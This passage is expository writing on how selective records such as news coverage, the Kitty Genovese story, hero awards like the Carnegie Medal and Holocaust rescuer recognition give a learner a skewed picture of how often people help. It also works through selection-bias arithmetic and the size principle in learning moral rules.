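Much of this was wrong. Manning, Levine and Collins, as described earlier, found no evidence for the 38 witnesses or their inactivity. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *The Bystander Effect Started from a Lie* adds details, partly from the trial and from documents that Joseph De May Jr., a local lawyer and historian, tracked down. There were two attacks, not three, and the second took place inside the building, so nobody could have watched the whole crime from a window. Some witnesses saw two shadowy figures and assumed that a couple was quarreling. One man shouted at the attacker, who left for a while. Sophia Farrar, a friend, rushed to Genovese as soon as she heard about the attack, and held her. Genovese was still alive when the police arrived.

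The paper also quoted a man who said he "didn't want to get involved." He was drunk, and he was gay at a time when homosexuality was illegal, so he had reason to avoid the police. He climbed over the roof to a neighbor's apartment and got her to call the police. 911 did not exist yet, and officers at the local station did not always welcome calls.

A radio reporter noticed at the time that the story was wrong and asked the *Times* journalist why he had left out the witnesses' accounts. "It would have ruined the story," he replied, according to Rutger Bregman's book *Humankind*, which the McGill article cites. The quote is third-hand, but it fits how the story spread. Commentators used the story to explain what television or city life had done to people. Manning and colleagues later checked the ten most popular undergraduate psychology textbooks and found that all of them included the case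 and claimed that nobody had intervened. Students were learning a report about one night in Queens as a fact about human nature.

The story also inspired research. In one experiment, participants sat alone in separate rooms and talked over headsets until one of the voices, which was a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help. This fell to 62% among those who had heard one other participant and 31% among those who had heard four. Psychologists call this the bystander effect, and a 2011 analysis of studies with 7,700 participants confirmed it.

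But the bystander effect concerns how likely each person is to help, while the story was about whether anyone helps. If five people each have a 31% chance of acting and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as the 85% for someone who is alone. People in a crowd do influence one another, so assuming independence is not quite right, but the calculation shows that a strong bystander effect is compatible with victims usually getting help.

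Even an accurate account of the murder would be a single case that editors chose because it was shocking. It would be better evidence that people expect neighbors to call the police than of how often neighbors do. Hardly anyone remembers the two bystanders who helped the police catch Moseley within a week of the murder. They disabled his car and called the police after he tried to steal a television from a house.

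### Do readers' beliefs follow the coverage?

The classic evidence that people don't discount skewed news enough comes from Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, to judge which cause of death in each pair was more common, and by how much. At the time, suicide killed about 1.3 times as many Americans as homicide. Only 32% of the students and 30% of the League members picked suicide, and the students' average estimate was that homicide was about five times as common as suicide.

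The researchers then went through 184 days of the local newspaper. It reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide and gave homicides 15 times as much space. It did not mention a single death from diabetes or breast cancer. When a separate group of students estimated the number of deaths from each cause, the number of deaths the newspaper reported predicted their errors better than any other single measure.

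This correlation does not prove that the newspaper caused the errors. Murders are vivid, which could make them both easier to remember and more attractive to editors. The students were also young and had probably known few people who died of strokes. Their estimates tracked the real death rates better than the newspaper's coverage did, so they did not simply believe the paper. Most likely, people start from a roughly correct picture, which publicity and vividness together distort.

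The mismatch in coverage extends beyond one small city and the 1970s. Seenthis' *Charting Death* quotes a follow-up by Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, who found about three times as many newspaper articles about homicides as about all diseases, although diseases killed about 90 times as many people by Lichtenstein and colleagues' figures. Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death* describes Calvin Isch's analysis of 823,406 articles from 1999 to 2020. He found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism. He also found that articles about chronic diseases usually emphasized what individuals should do differently, while those about sensational risks focused more on policy.

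Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half. The skew was very similar in all three outlets despite their very different politics, so a learner would do little to reduce it by reading both left-wing and right-wing news.

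Beliefs about crime show a similar pattern. Our World in Data cites a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. People who live in dangerous places or already worry about crime may follow such news more closely, so this is weak evidence that the news causes the concern. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, although crime fell a great deal over the period.

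Most of this evidence concerns how often things happen, and most causes of death are not acts. Iyengar's experiments come closer to injunctive norms because they show that coverage changes whom people hold responsible. If publicity can lead people to overestimate murder relative to suicide, it can presumably also distort their sense of how often people cheat or help strangers, which might affect what they expect of others and themselves.

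Warning people about the problem did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues told one group that media publicity and vividness lead to errors and asked them not to let these factors bias their answers. This group did no better than one that got no warning. In a second test, participants tried to improve answers that earlier participants had got badly wrong. Those who had read an explanation of the likely causes of the errors came closer to the truth 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who had not. Perhaps people who get a general warning still don't know how much more often the news covers one cause of death than another.

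## Which acts get labeled heroic?

News coverage can make an act famous without making it a model to imitate, as it does with murders. Headline writers and neighbors rarely explain why they call someone a hero, but award committees often publish their rules, so awards are useful for studying how people choose which acts to call heroic.

### The rules for the Carnegie Medal

The Carnegie Medal honors civilians who risk their lives to save others in the United States and Canada. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie largely set its rules in 1904. According to the Carnegie Hero Fund's *Award Consideration Process*, the fund considers about 800 nominations a year and awards medals for about 11% of them. Nominations come from the public and from media accounts, so news outlets had already covered some of the nominees. Investigators then try to get information from the nominee, the person rescued and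 eyewitnesses.

Each rule removes certain good acts from the sample. The examples and mistakes in this table are illustrations, not cases from the fund's files.

| Rule | An act it removes | What a learner might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody's life must be in imminent danger | Caring for a sick neighbor for years | Admirable conduct happens mostly in emergencies |
| The rescuer must knowingly take an extraordinary risk of death or serious injury | Throwing a rope to a drowning man from a pier | Helping is usually dangerous |
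| Anyone responsible for the victim's safety must go beyond the line of duty | A lifeguard's ordinary rescue | Most rescuers are untrained passersby |
| The fund must hear of the act within two years | A rescue that witnesses keep secret for a decade | People seldom rescue those who need to stay hidden |
| There must be conclusive evidence of the danger and the rescue | A rescue that nobody else saw | People help mostly when others are watching |

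Because the medal requires risk, its recipients can be harmful examples to learn from. Suppose two people see a man drowning. One jumps in after him, and the other runs for a life ring. Either might save him, but only the swimmer could win the medal, so someone who learned how to help from medalists alone would learn to jump. That learner would also overestimate the danger of helping. *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that 12 of the 94 people who received the medal in 2016 died in the attempt, but that figure excludes everyone who found a safe way to help.

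The rules accept failed attempts, which avoids a bias toward success that is common in other records. A swimmer who reaches a drowning person too late is still eligible, though people may be less likely to nominate him.

An older version of the Carnegie Medal rules, in CBS News' *Requirements for a Carnegie Medal*, excludes people who rescue immediate family members unless the rescuer dies or is severely injured. Rusch (2016), in *Studies on Documented Historical Cases of Civil and War Heroism*, likewise describes people who rescue relatives as generally ineligible, except in extreme cases. This exception makes rescuing a relative look more dangerous than it is. Suppose 1,000 people rescue strangers and 1,000 rescue close relatives, and in each group 5% die and another 5% are severely injured. All 1,000 who rescued strangers are eligible, and 5% of them died, while only 100 of those who rescued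 relatives are eligible, and half of them died. Someone who compared the two groups of medalists would think that rescuing a relative is ten times as deadly.

The older version of the family rule requires that "no full measure of responsibility exists between the rescuer and the rescued." Parents who save their children are excluded because people already expect this of them. Someone who saw only the medalists' names might conclude that parents rarely rescue their children, or that nobody expects them to. A learner who also knew the rule would have evidence of an injunctive norm that parents should rescue their children.

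### Does rarity make an act heroic?

Most people have no written rules for calling someone a hero, so psychologists have to infer what they are responding to. Kraft-Todd and Rand (2019) did this with three online surveys in *Rare and Costly Prosocial Behaviors Are Perceived as Heroic*. In the first, 102 people named real-life acts of heroism, which the researchers condensed into a list of 80, ranging from jumping on a grenade to admitting mistakes. In the second, 205 people each judged whether 20 of these acts were heroic.

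The researchers then chose five acts that more than 90% of the judges had called heroic and five that only 40% to 60% had. For each of the ten acts, a third group of 101 people estimated how many people in their community do it, how strongly people there think one is supposed to do it, how much it benefits the recipient, and how much the person doing it sacrifices.

People saw acts as more heroic when they seemed rarer and when they seemed to require more sacrifice. The association with rarity was more than twice as strong (standardized coefficients were −0.31 for how common an act seemed and 0.12 for sacrifice). The benefit to the recipient made no detectable difference. Neither did the belief that people are supposed to do the act, so the word "heroic" may be a poor guide to whether an act is required or goes beyond duty.

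These results are tentative because the surveys were exploratory and a different ten acts could have given different results, however many people rated them. The researchers also did not vary how rare an act was, so something else about the rare acts may have made them seem heroic.

The finding about benefit is especially doubtful. The survey asked about benefit "in terms of money, time, effort, etc.," which doesn't fit a saved life well. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the benefit of jumping on a grenade to save fellow soldiers at 69, and that of volunteering at a soup kitchen at 66. Benefit did matter in an experiment where 222 students read about someone rescuing a boy who had fallen through the ice on a pond. They rated the rescue as more heroic when the boy was in greater danger and when the rescuer took a greater risk.

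An act can also be rare either because few people would do it or because few people ever get the chance. Kraft-Todd and Rand asked how many people in the community do each act, not how many would do it if they had the chance, so their question does not measure a descriptive norm. Pulling a stranger out of a burning car is rare even if most people who come across one try to help. Someone who hears a rescuer called a hero should therefore not assume that most people would have failed to help.

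If rarity helps an act earn the label, the number of heroes is a misleading measure of how well people behave. For example, two towns might each have 100 emergencies. In the first, someone helps in 10 of them, and each helper has a 50% chance of being called a hero because help is unusual. In the second, someone helps in 90, and each helper has a 2% chance. The first town would have about five heroes and the second about two, although far more people get help in the second. Similarly, if a good act became more common over time, people might stop praising it, and a learner that counted only praised acts could mistake the improvement for a decline.

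### Heroes in China and the United States

The label also depends on who gives it. In *On Cultural Differences of Heroes* (Sun, Kinsella and Igou, 2023), 209 Chinese participants listed the features they associated with heroes. The researchers sorted the answers into 26 features, 18 of which had also appeared in earlier research with Western participants, including bravery and moral integrity. But a second Chinese group rated "patriotic" as the feature most closely related to their idea of a hero, and it had not appeared in the earlier Western research.

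In their last study, Sun and colleagues asked 297 Chinese and 294 American participants to judge three people. One jumped onto subway tracks to save someone who had fallen. Another could have retired but kept working "at the front line for countless families." The third led a successful campaign for their country's independence. Scores could range from 4 to 20.

| Participants | Subway rescuer | Front-line worker | Independence campaigner |
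|---|---|---|---|
| American | 17.2 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Chinese | 17.3 | 16.9 | 18.4 |

The two groups differed significantly only about the campaigner, whom the Chinese participants rated highest and the Americans lowest. Both groups thought all three were fairly heroic, so the study shows a difference in emphasis rather than incompatible ideas of heroism. The result may also depend on the example, because a campaign for national independence appeals to patriotism. A whistleblower or labor organizer might have scored differently.

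Even a modest difference in emphasis matters when an award honors only one kind of hero. Of the three, only the subway rescuer clearly fits the rules for the Carnegie Medal. A learner that took its idea of heroism from the medal would find no campaigners among its examples, however much people in China or elsewhere admired them.

### Women and men

The Chinese participants also associated heroes with masculinity more than the Americans did, but American awards have gone mostly to men too. For *The Heroism of Women and Men* (2004), the psychologists Selwyn Becker and Alice Eagly screened all 8,706 people who received the Carnegie Medal from 1904 to 2003. According to Rusch, roughly 90% were men.

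Becker and Eagly also looked at other ways of taking risks for people in need. In *Kvinnelige helter*, a short Norwegian summary of their work, Ommundsen (2004) reports that women outnumbered men among people who had rescued Jews during the Holocaust, living organ donors, volunteers for risky work in developing countries, and medical volunteers in war and disaster zones. Women were also the majority of living kidney donors in the more recent international figures in *An Analysis by the European Committee on Organ Transplantation*, making up 61.1% of the 27,586 donors whose sex was recorded.

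Men and women may behave differently, with men more willing to jump into a river to save someone and women more willing to donate a kidney. They may also have different opportunities, since physical strength makes some rescues easier and people can help only in emergencies they come across. Or people may notice and admire the same act more when a man does it. According to Ommundsen, Becker and Eagly leaned toward this last explanation for the medal figures.

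It is hard to tell whether women make up a high proportion of kidney donors because they are more willing to donate or because they have more opportunity. Many people donate to a spouse, and men receive transplants more often than women do, so wives probably get more chances to donate than husbands. *Gender and kidney transplantation* also cites researchers who suggest that women are more available as donors because they smoke less and are less likely to have a job.

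In the experiment about the boy on the ice, students rated the rescuer as equally heroic whether the rescuer was called Gary or Lisa. But when people in downtown Chicago named public heroes, they named mostly men, while the heroes they knew personally were women about as often as men. These were small studies, and a committee might judge differently from students. Still, the results suggest that people are willing to call a woman a hero once they hear what she did, but that women's heroism is less likely to become widely known.

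Rusch describes a study of 355 British newspaper reports of heroic behavior that confirmed the earlier findings about medalists, and treats it as independent evidence. The reports were not selected by the Carnegie committee, but they still cover only acts that received publicity. If reporters overlook women who rescue people, women will be missing from both the newspapers and the nominations that the fund draws from the media, so agreement between the two sources does not rule out this bias.

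The rule about relatives probably lowers the proportion of women too. In a study of 676 medalists that Rusch summarizes, the women were more likely than the men to have rescued relatives or people they knew. If the same is true of rescuers in general, the rule excludes a larger share of women's rescues than of men's. But it cannot explain most of the gap. If men and women carried out equally many rescues, and a fifth of the men's were of close relatives, about nine-tenths of the women's would have to be of close relatives for the rule alone to produce a list that was 90% male.

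Later work on the Holocaust shows that opportunity can depend on other people's prejudices. One study used files from Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, on 1,013 rescuers in the Netherlands. About 60% of the college-educated women helped save more than five Jews, compared with roughly 20% to 30% of the college-educated men and of the men and women without a college education. The college-educated women often had contacts across the country from their student days, and could travel without arousing much suspicion because the occupiers underestimated women. Some flirted with guards, feigned ignorance or pretended to be the mothers of the children they were moving. A rescuer's sex alone explained little, so a comparison of men's and women's heroism also has to account for education.

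The medal figures probably have two causes. Men probably carry out more of the sudden, physically dangerous rescues that the medal is for, and Carnegie chose to honor that kind of rescue rather than, for example, kidney donation. A learner who treated the medalists as a sample of everyone who takes risks for others would greatly underestimate how often women do so.

### The Medal of Honor in World War II

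The Medal of Honor is the highest American military decoration. More than a million Black Americans served in World War II, but for decades none of them had received the medal for it. Rusch reports 464 recipients for that war, including some honored long afterward. Black Americans made up about one in sixteen of those who served, so a proportional share would have been about 29.

But the Army put most Black soldiers in noncombatant units, where they had little chance to earn the medal, so a proportional share is not the right comparison. If this reduced the expected number of Black recipients from 29 to three, there would be about a 5% chance of having none. The absence of Black recipients therefore doesn't by itself show how much of the gap came from the Army's assignments and how much from its choice of whom to honor.

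In the early 1990s the Army commissioned a study from Shaw University, a historically Black university. According to Converse's *The Exclusion of Black Soldiers From the Medal of Honor*, the five historians' task included documenting the award process, identifying every Black soldier recommended for the medal, and listing those who had received the Distinguished Service Cross, the second-highest award.

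Garamone (1997) reports in *Army Finally Recognizes WWII Black Heroes* that researchers found no official document proving racial bias in the award policies, and no official proof that anyone had considered a Black soldier for the Medal of Honor. There was only anecdotal evidence that officers had recommended four of the men who eventually received it. A search for rejected nominations would have found little, because the nominations either never existed or left no official trace.

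The historians could document the conditions in which officers decided whom to recommend. The Army had entered the war assuming that Black soldiers made inferior combat troops. In the 92nd Division, a Black division, they found "a pattern of racial prejudice on the part of the white leadership." According to the National WWII Museum's *Honor Deferred*, the historians concluded that the reason for the lack of medals "most definitely lay in the racial climate and practice within the Army." This conclusion about the Army as a whole is well supported, but it does not establish what happened to each missing nomination.

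The team brought ten cases to the Army's attention, according to The History Reader's *Prejudice and the Medal of Honor*; the American Legion puts the number at eleven. The Army decided that seven of the men deserved the medal. Congress had to waive a time limit that had expired in 1952. President Clinton presented the medals on January 13, 1997, when Vernon Baker was the only one of the seven still alive.

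John Fox, a lieutenant, was directing artillery fire from a village in Italy in December 1944 when German soldiers closed in. He called for fire on his own position, and the shelling killed him. He was not awarded the Medal of Honor until 1997, although nothing about his act had changed. A learner who studied the list of recipients in 1996 would not have found him or any other Black soldier from World War II.

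The review could correct only part of the problem because it relied mainly on surviving records of soldiers whom the Army had already decorated or whom someone remembered recommending. If a white officer saw a Black soldier do something just as brave and wrote nothing down, a review fifty years later would probably miss it. It also couldn't show what the men in noncombatant units would have done in combat. Reviews for other groups followed, and Park University's *Background on Systematic Reviews* counts 30 more World War II veterans who received the medal between 2000 and 2018.

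### Righteous Among the Nations

Yad Vashem gives the title Righteous Among the Nations to non-Jews who risked their lives, freedom or positions to save Jews during the Holocaust. Rescuers must have intended to help, and must not have acted for payment or another reward. Somebody has to bring the case to Yad Vashem. The evidence is normally testimony from the people the rescuer helped, or documents that clearly establish what happened. Researchers look for further evidence in archives and interview survivors, and a commission headed by a Supreme Court justice decides.

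These standards make the title trustworthy, because people had reasons to exaggerate how much they had helped after the war, and testimony from survivors is hard to fake. But requiring strong evidence also leaves out many real rescuers.

The most obvious omissions are rescuers whose efforts failed. If soldiers found a family in a barn and killed both the family and the farmer, nobody may have been left to testify. Suppose 100 households each hid one person, and half of those people survived. If half the survivors later testified, and no documents existed for the other cases, Yad Vashem could recognize 25 households. All 25 would have succeeded, although only half of the original 100 did. A learner relying on these cases would badly underestimate the risk of hiding someone.

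Success did not guarantee recognition either. Many fugitives passed through several homes and may never have learned their helpers' real names, which was safer for everyone. A baby could not later describe the stranger who carried it across a border. Some survivors never told their stories, and some rescuers did not want attention. People who helped briefly, such as a clerk who knowingly accepted a forged document, were probably harder to trace than families that hid someone for two years.

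Yad Vashem's title Righteous Among the Nations honors non-Jews for selfless help, so its definition also excludes some rescuers. Jews who rescued other Jews are not eligible, however great the risk they took. Neither are people who sheltered Jews mainly for money, even if they saved lives. These exclusions make sense for the title, but they make the list of recipients a poor basis for estimating how many people rescued Jews or why they did it.

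### What can award winners alone teach a learner?

Heroism researchers have mostly studied award winners. Rusch found 12 studies that analyzed larger sets of documented cases, and 11 of them used recipients of the Carnegie Medal or the Medal of Honor. He warns that both sources contain only cases a committee thought worthy of an award.

One of these studies, *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought* (Rand and Epstein, 2014), examined whether people who risk their lives for others act on instinct or think first. The researchers listed everyone who received the Carnegie Medal between December 1998 and June 2012 and searched online news for interviews. They found 51 statements in which medalists explained their decisions. In one, a college student who had saved a woman from a car in a flash flood was thankful that she had been able to act without thinking.

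Participants rated the medalists' statements from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow). For comparison, they rated other people's accounts of decisions in which intuition or careful reasoning had worked out well. The medalists' statements averaged 2.61, close to the 2.84 for the intuitive accounts and far from the 6.23 for the reasoned ones. A computer analysis similarly found words related to inhibition in 13.5% of the medalists' statements, 8% of the intuitive accounts and 40% of the reasoned ones.

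Rand and Epstein also tested whether the medalists described their decisions as intuitive simply because they had no time to think. They had another 106 people read descriptions of the rescues and estimate how long each rescuer had before it would have been too late. The typical estimate was at least a minute in 36 of the 51 cases, and the medalists in these cases still described their decisions as intuitive. This makes lack of time a less likely explanation, though people who only read about a rescue may misjudge how much time there was.

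Rand and Epstein's study provides good evidence that medalists who talk to reporters usually describe acting without much thought. The researchers acknowledge that these accounts may not match how the medalists actually decided. Memories of frightening events can be unreliable, and both the medalists and the press chose which interviews the public would see. Medalists may also say "I just did it" because it sounds more modest than describing how they weighed their own life against a stranger's.

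The study cannot show that acting on instinct makes people more likely to help, because it includes nobody who failed to help. Suppose 1,000 people each come across a burning car, and 900 react on instinct while 100 stop to think. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second attempt a rescue, 90 rescuers will have acted on instinct and 30 will have thought first. Three-quarters of the rescuers acted on instinct, even though the people who stopped to think were three times as likely to try. The interviews would look much the same whether instinct encouraged people to help, discouraged them or made no difference.

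The medal's rules may also favor instinctive rescuers. Someone who stops to think may find a safer way to help, such as throwing a life ring, and so become ineligible. Medalists would then act on instinct more often than rescuers in general, even if every medalist described the decision accurately.

Comparing award winners with other people is more informative. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* (Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues, 2023) compared 347 people who had made unusual sacrifices for others, including 27 Carnegie medalists, with 207 people who had not. The medalists scored higher on honesty-humility, a personality trait that includes being unwilling to exploit others, and reported less personal distress in emergencies. Some of the other groups, such as people who had donated a kidney to a stranger, were more willing than the comparison group to give up money for distant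 acquaintances. The medalists did not differ significantly from the comparison group on this, but so few of them took part that the study could have missed a real difference.

Midlarsky, Fagin Jones and Corley (2005), in *Personality Correlates of Heroic Rescue During the Holocaust*, came closer to the comparison a learner needs. They gave personality tests to 80 verified rescuers, 73 bystanders and 43 people who had emigrated from Europe before the war. Using the results, they could assign 80.2% of the participants to the right group, compared with 41% if they had called everyone a rescuer. But they tested people long after the war, and saving someone, or failing to, may change how people see themselves.

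The comparison group in Rhoads and colleagues' study is limited in a different way, because most of its members had probably never had the chance to pull someone from a fire, and some might have done it given the chance. To learn why some people act and others do not, researchers would also need to find people who stood near the same burning car and stayed back, but the Carnegie Hero Fund has no reason to collect their names.

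## What does a learner infer from a skewed record?

Police files, news stories and medal lists leave out different acts, but they all mislead because some acts are more likely than others to be recorded. A learner that knows how much more likely can calculate the size of the error with simple arithmetic.

### How recording rates change the odds

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the ratio of cases in which something happens to cases in which it doesn't. If bystanders help in 90 of 100 fights, the odds of help are 90 to 10, or 9 to 1.

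Take two kinds of case, such as fights with help and fights without. The number of each kind in the record is the number that happened times the recording rate for that kind. Dividing one by the other gives

odds in the record = true odds × (recording rate of the first kind / recording rate of the second kind)

Suppose 1,000 fights break out in a city and bystanders help in 900 of them. Fights that somebody calms down are rarely recorded, so suppose the record includes 1% of the fights with help and 50% of those without. It then contains 9 fights with help and 50 without. A learner who assumes the record is representative will conclude that bystanders help 15% of the time (9 out of 59), when they actually help 90% of the time. In the formula, true odds of 9 to 1 times a recording ratio of 1/50 give 0.18 to 1, which is the same as 9 to 50.

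The distortion depends only on the ratio of the two recording rates. If they were 2% and 100%, the record would be twice as long and just as misleading. Recording more of only one kind of fight can increase the distortion. If the police recorded every fight without help but still only 1% of those with help, the apparent rate of help would drop from 15% to 8%.

This table shows what the record would suggest at different ratios if bystanders really help in 90% of fights.

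| How many times likelier a fight without help is to enter the record | Apparent rate of help |
|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely) | 90% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 50 | 15% |
| 81 | 10% |

The ratios of 3 and 81 are the ones from the earlier examples of the police files and the well-meaning news outlet.

When acts pass through several filters in a row, the ratios multiply. For example, fights without help might be five times as likely as fights with help to enter police files and, once there, ten times as likely to reach the news. The first filter alone would lower the apparent rate of help from 90% to 64%, and the second alone would lower it to 47%. Together they would lower it to 15%. Filters can also cancel out, as when failures are more likely to leave a record but successes are more likely to win a prize. A learner who sees only the final collection cannot tell whether the filters have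 cancelled out.

Deciding whether to help also requires knowing how often help works, and the record can be skewed in the other direction on this question. Suppose 1,000 people each try to rescue someone from a river and 300 succeed. Survivors tell reporters about the people who saved them, so 20% of the successes enter the record, compared with 2% of the failures. The record then holds 60 successes and 14 failures, so rescue attempts appear to succeed 81% of the time when the true rate is 30%.

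An error of this size can change what the learner does. Suppose the learner could instead call a rescue team that saves half the people it is called to help. A learner who believed the 81% figure would still jump in. Out of every 100 people in the water, 30 would survive instead of 50, and some of the rescuers would drown too.

A learner who relied on both records would think that bystanders rarely help and that help usually works. Both beliefs are wrong in these examples, and together they make bystanders look callous, because people seem to be refusing to do something that usually works. These factual errors could then lead the learner to misjudge what people ought to do, for example by blaming bystanders more harshly than someone who knew the true figures would.

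### When selection does no harm

A learner can still infer the right answer from a record that is far from a random sample. This happens when the chance of recording a case depends only on features of the situation that the learner can see, and not on what people did or how others judged it. The ratio in the formula is then one among cases that share those features.

For example, suppose half of the 1,000 fights happen on busy streets and half on quiet ones. Cameras capture 50% of the fights on busy streets and 4% of those on quiet streets, whether or not anyone helps.

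| | All fights | Fights with help | Recorded fights | Recorded fights with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy streets | 500 | 475 (95%) | 250 | 237.5 (95%) |
| Quiet streets | 500 | 425 (85%) | 20 | 17 (85%) |

The expected record gives the right rate of help for each kind of street, although it contains very few fights from quiet streets. A learner who pooled all the recorded fights would estimate the citywide rate at about 94% instead of 90%, because busy streets are overrepresented. To correct this, the learner would also need to know that half of all fights happen on quiet streets.

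A learner can't correct for a skewed record without seeing what the selection depends on. Suppose camera operators prefer to save footage of fights that look dangerous, and danger also makes bystanders more likely to step in. Someone who watches the clips can compare fights that look equally dangerous, but someone who reads only "two men fought outside a bar" can't, and will overestimate how often people help.

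When the chance that an event is recorded depends on what people did, the record is not good evidence of how common the behavior is (the descriptive norm), but it can still be good evidence of whether people approve of it (the injunctive norm). A newspaper might cover only fights in which nobody helped and report each time whether people blamed the bystanders. Readers could not learn from it how often bystanders help. But if blame had no effect on which fights the paper covered, they could learn how often people blame bystanders who don't help.

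Outrage makes a story more newsworthy. Suppose bystanders fail to help in 100 fights, and people blame them in 40. A newspaper covers half of those 40 fights but only 5% of the other 60, which makes 20 stories with blame and 3 without. Readers will see blame in 87% of the stories and may conclude that nearly everyone considers helping a duty, even though people blamed the bystanders in only 40% of the fights.

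If selection depends only on the outcome, a learner can judge an effect correctly by comparing odds, but comparing percentages can mislead it. Suppose someone gets hurt in 90 of the 900 fights where someone helps and in 50 of the 100 where no one does. The police record 60% of the fights with an injury and 10% of the rest, whether or not anyone helped. In their files, someone gets hurt in 40% of the fights with help and 86% of those without, so help seems to cut the risk by about half, when it actually cuts it from 50% to 10%. But the odds of injury are nine times as high without help both in the files and in reality, because the ratio of recording rates is the same for both groups and cancels out.

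### Why more data does not help

With only 59 recorded fights, the apparent 15% rate of help has the usual margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so a careful learner would guess that the true rate is between 6% and 24%. If the record grew a hundredfold with the same skew, the margin would shrink to about 1 point and the range to between 14% and 16%. The true rate is 90%, so the extra data would make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

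The margin of error covers only random sampling error, which averages out as a sample grows. A difference in recording rates skews every batch of data in the same way, so adding more data doesn't correct it. Even 20 fights picked at random from all fights would be more useful than 5,900 from the skewed record, since there is about a 96% chance that at least 16 of the 20 would be fights in which someone helped.

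More data helps if it comes from a source that has a different selection bias. A second newspaper adds little if its editors prefer the same kinds of stories as the first newspaper's editors, as they seem to when covering causes of death.

### How many cases does a rule cover?

Learners also have to work out what a rule covers. A child whose father tells her off for shoving her brother learns that shoving is against the rules, but not whether she may stand by while somebody else shoves him.

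Philosophers and psychologists have used the *size principle* to explain how people might settle such questions. Among the hypotheses that fit the examples, the one that allows the fewest possibilities gets the most support. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates this with a friend who owns dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it twelve times without showing it. Every roll comes up below six. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but they would be a strange coincidence with the ten-sided one. Any particular sequence of such rolls is (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided die.

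The same reasoning applies to rules. Suppose a learner is considering two rules. The narrow rule forbids injuring people, and covers hitting, kicking, shoving and throwing things at someone. The broad rule also forbids letting people get hurt, so it covers those four kinds of case and four more: watching a beating without stepping in, leaving an injured person on the ground, not calling an ambulance, and not warning someone of danger.

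The learner then reads about three violations: a punch, a kick and a shove. If each kind of violation is equally likely to come up, the probability of these three examples is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule and (1/8)³, or 1 in 512, under the broad rule. The examples therefore favor the narrow rule by 8 to 1, and a learner who started out undecided should now be about 89% sure of it.

But this calculation assumes that the other four kinds of violation could have appeared. Suppose the examples come from surveillance footage that operators save only when they see someone attack another person. The record would then contain only the first four kinds of violation under either rule, so the probability of the three examples would be 1 in 64 under both. The examples would favor neither rule, and the learner could not tell from them whether standing by is allowed.

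If failures to act are recorded at a fraction r of the rate for attacks, three examples of attacks favor the narrow rule by (1 + r)³ to 1. That ratio is 8 to 1 when both are recorded at the same rate (r = 1) and 1 to 1 when failures to act are never recorded (r = 0). Most real records fall between these extremes. When r is 0.1, the ratio is only about 1.3 to 1.

More examples make the mistake worse. With ten attacks and no failures to act, a learner who assumed equal recording rates would favor the narrow rule by 1,024 to 1. If r were really a tenth, the evidence would favor it by only 2.6 to 1.

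The size principle also depends on whether the examples come from a list of violations. Suppose someone picks events without regard to the rule and then marks each as a violation or not. The punch, the kick and the shove are violations under both rules, so they would not favor either. Psychologists call this weak sampling, as opposed to strong sampling, in which the examples come from the category the learner is trying to identify. The three attacks are less informative under weak sampling, but the learner may also see a failure to act that has been marked as a violation or not.

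### Causing harm and allowing it

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that the size principle explains why people interpret rules narrowly. A rule against causing some outcome is narrower than a rule to minimize it, because the rule to minimize also applies when someone else would cause the outcome. A child could then learn the narrower rule even from scant and ambiguous evidence, without any inborn moral grammar or emotional reaction.

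In their experiments, participants had to infer a rule from an example of someone violating it. After seeing a single case in which a person intentionally caused an outcome, participants inferred that the rule was *act-based*, meaning that it prohibited causing the outcome but not allowing it to happen.

The size principle alone does not explain such a quick inference. If the narrow rule covers four kinds of case and the broad rule covers eight, one example favors the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. People may expect rules to be act-based before they see any examples. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people acquire this expectation because most of the rules they learn are act-based. They call this kind of general expectation about rules an *overhypothesis*.

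The studies tested this by changing which rules people learned first. Compared with participants who had learned three act-based rules, those who had learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing one. Learning three such rules had a stronger effect than learning one. In the last study, participants who had seen laws that punish even accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents. These results show that experience can shape the expectation. That makes it plausible that the expectation originally comes from experience, but the studies can't rule out an innate contribution.

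If Ayars and Nichols are right, a skewed record could affect how people interpret rules it does not mention. Attacks leave injuries and witnesses, while a failure to help often leaves nothing to write about. A learner who sees mostly violations like attacks may come to expect that rules in general concern only what people do, and apply this expectation to a new rule after a single example. The expectation would be wrong for rules such as the Swiss law on failing to help.

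May reviews a book in which Nichols develops the theory further. According to May, recorded conversations suggest that adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do, which fits the theory. But May points out that people often wrong each other through omissions and carelessness, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can reply that learners will adopt broader rules once they get evidence for them. This reply works only if the evidence reaches them, and few people write about not getting an answer to an email.

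May also objects that the learner's evidence in the theory is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation, which is not always a good guide to what is wrong. A learner can therefore reason well from the examples and still learn a bad rule. Knowing how the examples were selected would help the learner identify the rule people follow, but not judge whether that rule is good.

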